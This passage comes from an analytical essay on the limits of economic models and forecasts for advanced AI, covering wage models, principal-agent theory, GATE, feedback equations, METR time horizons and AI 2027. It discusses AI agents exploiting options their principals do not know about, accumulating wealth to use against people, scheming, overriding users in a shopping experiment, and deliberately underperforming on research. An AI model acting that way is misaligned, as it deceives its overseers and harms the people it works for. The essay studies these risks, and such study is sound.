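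*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that computers can eventually do all work and that nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them, but it reaches a more optimistic result. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed to replace an hour of a person's work eventually stops falling, and that each unit of computing power has a steady value because it could produce something else. If replacing a nurse for an hour uses computing power that could otherwise produce $60 worth of goods, employers will pay her up to $60 for that hour, however large the economy becomes. In his model, average wages end up higher than they were before machines could do everything, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

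Economists can agree on what limits wages and still disagree about whether wages will rise or fall. A survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, includes some predictions that wages will fall and others that they will rise more slowly than output.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* applies the same reasoning in far more detail. An *em* is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's job. Since ems are easy to copy, Hanson expects them to earn little more than the cost of their hardware. He also predicts the layout of their cities, their working habits and their love lives. He can attempt this because ems would have human minds, so existing research about people should partly apply to them. An AI system trained from scratch might have very different goals, and much less of the book would apply to it.

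### Hammers, feathers and black boxes

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this kind of reasoning for several weeks in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought research on innovation and economic growth would apply to machine minds. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to be unlike anything in that research, and was astonished that anyone would compare it with earlier inventions such as the computer mouse.

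Hanson argued in his defence that people can understand anything new only by ignoring most of its details. His example in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) was that to work out how much energy a hammer delivers, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses to recoil, but not its exact shape or material. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that no such simplification is neutral, because to give two things the same name is to predict that they will behave alike, which was the point in dispute. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and people always have to understand it using ideas they learned from old things.

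He also proposed a rule, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarised as using ideas that have worked on familiar cases rather than inventing ones that apply only to the distant future. The rule would exclude many theories about superintelligence that nobody can test. Hanson's *Vet Abstractions* gives the use of untested ideas as his main criticism of discussions about AI risk.

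However, a model that succeeds in familiar cases can still fail in new ones. Friedman also illustrated this, using the formula for how long an object takes to fall in a vacuum. Despite the air, the formula works very well for a metal ball dropped from a roof, but it works very badly for a feather. Someone who had tested it on a hundred different balls would have had good reason to trust it. The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is largely about whether economic models that have worked in familiar cases will also work for advanced AI.

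Yudkowsky complained more specifically that Hanson treated the agents in his models as black boxes, much like humans but cheaper and more numerous, when the important changes would come from redesigning the minds inside. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, found this odd, because people usually criticise economists for modelling agents that are too unlike humans. Economists' standard agents are selfish, know everything, live forever and never make a mistake, so an economist usually can't tell whether the agents in a model are people or AIs. Hanson agreed that a better model might add some things only AIs can do, such as copying themselves, buying and selling parts of minds, or revealing their inner workings to prove that they are honest.

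Hanson has a good point that an economist who assumes an agent makes no mistakes will probably be closer to the truth about a far more capable system than about a person. But his argument does not help her find out what the system wants, or explain how the law would stay in force. One reader replied that it seemed like science fiction to assume that people would keep their property in the long run, given everything superintelligent beings with unknown motives might do.

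### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised a general form of this worry in 1976. Economists were then advising governments using statistical patterns in past data. Lucas argued that many of these patterns depend on what people expect the government to do, so a pattern may no longer hold when the government changes its policy.

Suppose a city finds that only 2% of its drivers park illegally, and dismisses its traffic wardens to save money. The figure is accurate, but the wardens were keeping it low, and illegal parking soars once they are gone. An economist would have made a better prediction by considering what drivers want. If a parking space costs $5, and wardens catch one illegal parker in ten and fine them $80, then parking illegally costs $8 on average and most drivers pay the $5, but without wardens parking illegally costs nothing.

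Forecasters who expect AI to raise wages because earlier machines did so are in the same position as the city. Hanson's model is less vulnerable to this problem because it derives wages from costs and choices, so it can fit two centuries of rising wages and also predict that wages will fall.

But Lucas's remedy works only if people's goals stay the same when the policy changes. Drivers still want to park cheaply after the wardens leave. Developers can give an AI system different goals the next time they train it, and a system that designs its successors might do the same. An economist would then have to predict the goals too. She might expect a system to seek money and computing power, since they are useful for most goals, but she would have little idea what it would do once it had them.

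### Is AI labour or capital?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about advanced AI. He meant AI that could do what ambitious adults do, such as starting and running a company, learning new skills and operating any robot after a little practice.

Byrnes objected to dividing the economy into labour, meaning people, and capital, meaning equipment. Because an AI system is not a person, economists tend to class it as capital, along with machines that mould plastic. But unlike those machines, AI might one day be able to found companies. Readers replied that economists already have richer categories, such as human capital, and that many of them don't expect AI to gain such abilities. Some economists agreed with Byrnes. One professor had already proposed replacing labour and capital with hardware, which does physical work,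 and software, which processes information. Hanson had avoided this mistake in his 1998 model by counting machine workers as labour.

Byrnes also argued that the market for such AI could never settle at a stable price. When more people join an economy, they create new work as well as doing it, so wages need not fall for long. Manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. In his view, both effects would apply to AI. It would become cheaper as companies made more of it, but its work would stay valuable, so making more would always be profitable. As a precedent, he cited the growth of the human population from a few thousand to eight billion.

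One reader objected that supply can equal demand at every moment even as the price changes, and that economists study growing economies all the time. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the process. Byrnes replied that designers would find ways around any shortage, since human brains manage with sugar, water and oxygen.

Hanson's 1998 paper partly supports Byrnes. In one version of its model, technology improves as the economy gains experience. If the exponent for human labour drops from 0.25 to 0.241 because machines have taken over a few jobs, the economy doubles every 13 months instead of every 16 years. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. Standard economics can therefore describe a runaway process like the one Byrnes had in mind, but the model is too sensitive to this exponent to be trusted to predict how fast the economy will grow.

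Byrnes also objected that a very cheap invention can transform people's lives while adding little to gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output. A reader agreed that GDP leaves out free things such as Wikipedia, but thought it would still reflect a technology that transformed many industries at once.

His last objection was that economics courses teach students to look for trades that benefit both sides, but an agent can sometimes gain more by killing people and taking what they own than by trading with them, as the history of colonialism shows. The replies about prices and categories do not answer this objection. It challenges the assumption that owners keep their property, and the growth models cannot be used to test that assumption because they are built on it.

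### Hiring someone cleverer than yourself

Economists study agents that might cheat. In a *principal-agent model*, a *principal* hires an *agent* to do something, but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Suppose that a homeowner hires a gardener to save a sick tree. If the gardener works hard, which he dislikes as much as losing $20, the tree has an 80% chance of surviving. If he doesn't, the chance is 40%. The owner cannot watch him, so she offers to pay him a bonus if the tree survives.

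Hard work raises the gardener's chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so he will work hard only if 40% of the bonus is at least $20, the cost of his effort. The owner must therefore offer a bonus of $50. If he works hard, he will receive $40 on average, and the $20 above the cost of his effort is an *agency rent*. If the owner could watch him work, she could pay him only $20.

A more skilled gardener doesn't necessarily cost her more. If his hard work gives the tree a 90% chance, a $40 bonus is enough, and his rent falls to $16.

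Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used this research to argue against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose control. Hanson interpreted this as a claim that agency rents would become enormous. He replied that the agents in economists' models are usually perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet their rents are usually modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

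A reader of Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), pointed out that Hanson's summary could also be true if nobody had ever modelled the problem. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, found that this was nearly the case. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take.

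Suppose the gardener knows of a $5 chemical that the owner has never heard of. It is certain to keep the tree green until he collects his bonus, but it then poisons the whole garden, which costs her $1,000. With the $50 bonus, using the chemical earns him $45, while hard work earns him $20 on average after subtracting his effort. The owner, who expected to lose $20 to agency rent, loses her garden instead. If she had known about the chemical, she could have delayed the bonus for a year.

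Here the sceptics' second step is correct. Unlike a model of sugar taxes, which doesn't need a list of recipes, this model needs a list of the gardener's options, and the one that matters is missing. Adding the chemical to the model would not help much because, as Carlier and Davidson argued, the bad result then follows directly from the assumption that the agent has a harmful option the principal doesn't know about. The original question was whether a real AI system would have such an option.

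They also thought Hanson had misread Christiano, who told them that he expected only ordinary agency rents. He worried that AI systems would slowly grow rich from those rents and later use their wealth against people. Principal-agent models cover what an agent gains from its job, but not how it later uses those gains.

Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, and that if this made the usual models fail, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He concluded that his critics had to claim either that AI would make people unaware in a very different way or on a very different scale, or that models of unawareness would add to the research. He thought anyone who made the second claim should write such models. Carlier and Davidson answered that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would make people unaware on a much larger scale than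 any employer is today. They accepted that such a break with the past counts somewhat against the scenario.

They thought that a related danger belonged more naturally to public economics, whose subjects include choices that harm third parties. A principal might know that an agent could do something disastrous without knowing what it would be. In a war, she might hire it anyway because her enemies would otherwise gain an advantage. The rest of humanity would share the risk. This is a prediction about how people behave, which economists have plenty of experience studying.

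Another approach is to write a contract that works even if the agent has options that nobody has thought of. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that, under fairly general conditions, the contract with the highest guaranteed payoff for the employer gives the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose a shop owner gives her manager half the takings, and she knows of one plan that would bring in $100 and cost him $20 in effort. That plan would leave him with $30, so he will choose another only if it gives him at least as much. The other plan must therefore bring in at least $60, and the owner is sure to get at least $30 even if she knows nothing about it. The guarantee holds only if the takings are all she cares about and the manager cannot make her lose anything else.

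Later work covers agents who hide their options. In a model that Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni published in 2024, an expert sometimes gains by leaving the person who hired him unaware of some options, because she then gives him more freedom to choose among the rest. This result is less obvious than the ones Carlier and Davidson had seen, and suggests they were too pessimistic about such models. But Auster and Pavoni still had to know every option, including the hidden ones.

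Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to language models that work as agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have definitions for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the economics with the law on people who act for others. In a 2023 experiment by Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode the wishes of the person they were working for in a simple online shopping task, though an analyst could easily see what they had done.

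### GATE and its benevolent planner

Some economic models now combine the development of AI with its effects on the whole economy. A detailed example is GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, which the research group Epoch AI described in *GATE* (2025). It has three parts:

1. Spending on chips and research produces *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
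2. Training AI on more effective compute lets it do a larger fraction of the tasks in the economy. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce goods. People consume some of the output, and the rest pays for more chips, research and equipment, which starts the cycle again.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the economy's output, much as a restaurant with a hundred cooks and one waiter can serve only so many meals. One parameter in the model sets how severe this limit is. In a simplified calculation with the default value, unlimited machine labour in 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's effective labour by only about 2.5, even if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, compared with almost 350 if machines could do 90% of tasks.

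With the default settings of the *GATE* model, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, call this extremely unlikely, so they try a more cautious version in which investors are unsure how far automation can go, research pays off less for those who fund it, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year by the time AI can do 40% of tasks. They conclude that nobody should be very confident that such rapid growth is impossible, or that it is certain. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) also warns against treating the results as precise predictions.

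The default version also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, the largest project that Potlogea and Ho mention. The difference is a clue to what is missing, but they are not sure why it is so large.

Part of the reason may be that GATE has a single benevolent planner, who divides the world's income between consumption and investment to give people the best possible lives over time. In the default version, this planner also knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will need. Real investors don't know this, and they care about their own profits. The model has no rival AI companies, so it can't represent a company rushing a release to beat a competitor or keeping a powerful system secret. It also has no wages or prices, so it can't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Restrepo.

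GATE's digital workers make no decisions. They cannot ask for payment, refuse a task, hide what they can do or choose what to research. A user can change the cost of chips or the speed of automation, but no setting gives the workers goals that differ from the planner's.

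## Trend and feedback models, and how their forecasts have done

The simplest models of AI research contain no decisions, unlike GATE, in which a planner decides how much the world spends on chips. They describe a feedback loop in which better software does more research and the research improves the software. Researchers use them to calculate whether this loop speeds up or slows down.

### A loop with two exponents

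Let *A* be the level of AI software, on a scale where *A* doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI workers. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. A common version of the model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* slows the same group of researchers by about 29%.

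While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* grows in step with *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI workers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With β = 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

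| β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 31 months | 17 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them fit into about 15 years. Software cannot become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding before then, but the equation does not show when.

The equation has no term for what the AI systems choose to do. *L* counts their labour as if they all worked as hard as they could on whatever their developers wanted. If half of them secretly stopped, progress would slow by about a third, since 0.5^0.6 is 0.66. A modeller could easily add that effect, but would first need a separate prediction that the systems would stop.

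### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky examined the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He asked whether each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and compared the problem to a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

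Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and each improvement does not seem to have taken longer and longer to evolve. He inferred that returns on better brains had not diminished sharply, at least up to the human level. But selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as our ancestors' social lives became more complicated, which would hide diminishing returns. Our ancestors also didn't use their better brains to improve brains, so their evolution gives only indirect evidence about a feedback loop in which systems use their intelligence to increase it.

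Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, doubts the growth assumptions behind such a loop. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that the claim of sustained acceleration is surprising and needs strong evidence. He also argued that research usually gets harder, with computer chips as one example. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

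Under the equation, however, that example supports acceleration, because the loop can continue while ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so β was only about a fifth of λ. If the number of chip designers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have sped up enormously.

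The figure for chips may not apply to AI software. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated λ/β for several kinds of program, with wide margins of error. They got about 0.8 for Stockfish, which implies a feedback loop that slows down, and more than 1 for computer vision, which implies one that speeds up.

Thorstad has a better argument about what the growth would achieve. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Suppose that each doubling of *A* adds 50 Elo points to a chess program. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient and add 500 points. The program would then score about 95% against the original version, which is a large improvement but not an explosion. The equation predicts only *A*, so a forecaster needs a separate argument to get from *A* to what an AI system can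 do.

### Seven hours or 27

Trends in measured ability avoid that problem, and people can check them within a few years. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues) put the best model's time horizon at about an hour, doubling about every seven months. The trend implied a horizon of about seven hours (2^(20/7)) twenty months later. Kinniment and colleagues then reported up to 27 hours.

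The forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 27, so by the usual standard the trend was a useful prediction, though inaccurate. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is equivalent to doubling about every four months. Bloom and colleagues had noticed that progress since 2024 might be about that fast, and a forecaster who used four months instead of seven would have predicted 32 hours. The choice was less clear in March 2025, when the faster trend was based on about a year of data and the slower one on six.

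The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR changed the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old tasks could not have produced a reliable figure of 27 hours, so nobody can test the 2025 trend at that length with the tasks it was based on.

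When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it combined the new results with the old ones for models from before 2023, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. That is somewhat reassuring, but the November tasks differ more because they include much longer and more open-ended work. Models might do better or worse on them for reasons unrelated to length.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when few people had tried a task or none had finished it. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is well above the trend's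 seven hours, and an error that affected all tasks equally would also have shifted the starting hour. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth before 2025 was in this easier range. This flaw can't explain why the trend's forecast was too low, however, because the growth from one hour to 27 hours was above that range.

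In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the measured horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. By March, Cotra had abandoned her January median of 24 hours and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She meant the horizon on tasks like METR's old ones, and she doubted that her colleagues could build enough of them to measure it. The 27-hour figure therefore does not refute her second forecast, but it also gives no reason to prefer that forecast to her first.

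*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and projected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The rise from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months was nearly as fast, doubling about every four months, though that average could hide a recent slowdown.

### What a time horizon leaves out

People can misread a measure even when a forecast predicts it correctly. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. The task times also come from human testers who were new to each task, and a professional who knows the project would usually be much faster.

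Time horizons depend even more on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected horizons to be about four times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, they seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's.

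Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much bigger gap. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's work, using tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to convert other test scores into time horizons, which could account for some of the gap. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly a year and a half at the recent pace, so anyone forecasting when AI will do a company's real work needs to account for it.

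METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, considering none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A trend line fitted to coding tasks would not have shown either weakness.

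### AI 2027 after a year and a half

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of this kind. It is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small group that published it.

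The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers about its forecast. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a smaller chance could still think the event will probably happen after 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

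In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantities they could measure were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 13 months after publication would happen after 20 months. More data raised the figure to about 75% by July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

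An average like this can hide the most important number, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, as in the feedback equation, that speed-up makes everything else accelerate. In February the authors estimated that it was only about 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average well above that. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about 80% of the predicted level and has since exceeded the prediction.

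Other forecasts in the scenario depended on people's decisions, and these have had mixed results. The authors expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and give them a much larger share of its computing power, and they think they would have heard by now if it had. They also expected the best Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones, and in August they judged this roughly right. They were most wrong about public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey question they had chosen.

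### Five forecasts in 20 months

The group's AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, is a more detailed version of the feedback loop. It separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and includes the computing power that experiments need. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, applies the same test to all the company's researchers.

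| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Smaller speed-up expected from AI before it can do all coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; impressive new models |
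| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress |

Revising dates in both directions is consistent with good forecasting, because a good forecaster cannot know whether the next piece of evidence will favour an earlier or a later date. One whose dates always moved later would be repeating the same mistake. But some of these revisions came as much from the forecasters' judgement as from data. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

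The group has since relied less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. One alternative uses only three numbers to project how much AI will speed up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

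Forecasters who disagree widely about how much AI speeds up programmers today can still agree on the date to within two years, if they agree about the doubling time. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about four times. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

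In August, three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which encouraged him. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would have been.

### A result the model had almost ruled out

On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which is some evidence against Thorstad's view, at least at today's level of ability.

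In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. That was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, though the scenario's central variable had been far behind schedule in February. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

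The group responded by rerunning the model and keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because fewer of the remaining histories were accelerating so steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

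Keeping only the matching histories treats METR's very uncertain estimate as a fact. If progress were really only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, and the model would have little to explain. Suppose METR was three times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was 1.7 or more than if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should then raise it to about 11%, not 100%. There was good reason to trust the model less than that, because many of its parts were untested and other evidence also pointed to faster progress. But the forecast date depends heavily on whether one doubts the model or the measurement.

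Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### What experts expected

Surveys of researchers are less detailed but cover far more people. The largest, by AI Impacts in 2023, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer.

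Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation. Their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, although such machines could presumably do every job. The difference in wording changed the forecast far more than a year of new evidence did. Researchers know a great deal about AI, but few have practice assigning probabilities to dates.

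People with that practice have not done better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament for AI experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

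On that single question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. In early 2022, Christiano, who expected steadier progress, publicly gave almost the same event an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. One event that happens despite a 2% forecast doesn't prove the forecast was mistaken, but the same forecasters also gave low probabilities to the progress that followed on several other AI tests.

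Kokotajlo did better with a method that many forecasters distrust, writing a year-by-year story about the near future. *What 2026 Looks Like* was written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted that in 2023 companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their largest models, and that excitement about chatbots would be everywhere. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, and its chief executive said that training had cost more than $100 million. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to be much more effective than it has been so far. The story gave no probabilities, so it has no Brier score, and people might not remember it if it had turned out badly.

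### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are unusually easy to test, because a computer can check a proof. Forecasters have underestimated this progress for years. In 2021, when the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, professional forecasters predicted 12.7% for mid-2022 and about 50% for 2025. The actual figure in mid-2022 was 50.3%.

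The AI Impacts survey included the much harder task of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Each of these seven problems carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The researchers' answers gave an even chance of success within 27 years, or by about 2050. Of the 39 specific tasks in the survey, they expected this one to take the longest.

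Three years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with Claude. It was the most famous of many AI proofs that year. Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, so a strict reader of the survey question might not count the proof as the AI's own work. Even so, a forecast of 2050 looks much too late.

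The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of more than 300 experts the looser question of whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help people solve one. In the early rounds, in 2025, the median expert gave about a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. An expert with that view was probably surprised by the date of the event, though not by the event itself.

Judging the experts by the Riemann hypothesis alone makes them look worse than they were. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and a fair grade would count all of them, including wiring a new house, which the researchers expected robots to manage in about 17 years. People also talk much more about famous tasks that AI completes early than about obscure ones it still fails. But the errors about mathematics go back to 2021 and are all in the same direction, so bad luck with one question doesn't fully explain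 them.

These errors also differ from the ones the cat comparison would lead us to expect. Forecasters misjudged how soon a system would be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they knew what it would be trying to do, since people had chosen the problem in 1859. They could also describe success exactly, using concepts humans already had. Predicting the steps of the proof would have been an action prediction, and anyone who could make it would have had the proof.

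### Whose decisions these forecasts tested

People made most of the decisions behind these results. Companies chose how many chips to buy and which skills to train, and researchers chose the tasks and the goals. When time horizons grew faster than the trend, developers were getting more of what they wanted. No forecaster in these examples had to predict what a far more capable system would decide to do in pursuit of its own goal, so their record on time horizons and Olympiad medals, whether perfect or poor, doesn't show whether such decisions can be predicted.

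The separation may not last. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the speed-up at Anthropic, forecasts for 2027 already depend partly on how AI systems do their work. A future system that chose experiments its developers did not understand, or did worse research than it could, would change *L* in the feedback equation in a way that earlier trends do not reflect.

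## Whether forecasters should try anyway

Forecasters have no track record to guide them in predicting the choices of a far more capable system. The practical arguments about whether to try concern what people would lose by giving up and how accurate a forecast must be before anyone should act on it.

### Bostrom's tracks

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who believed the strong unknowability claim would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not tell whether their actions would make the later world better or worse.

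This argument is a problem for people who claim that nothing can be known about the future but still recommend a policy, whether to slow AI down or speed it up. It does not show that their claim is false, since the future could be unknowable however inconvenient that is.

Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might be only one. He also suggested that forecasters could study values, because people will create the first superintelligence and can influence what it wants, and its technology will then let it make the world fit those wants.

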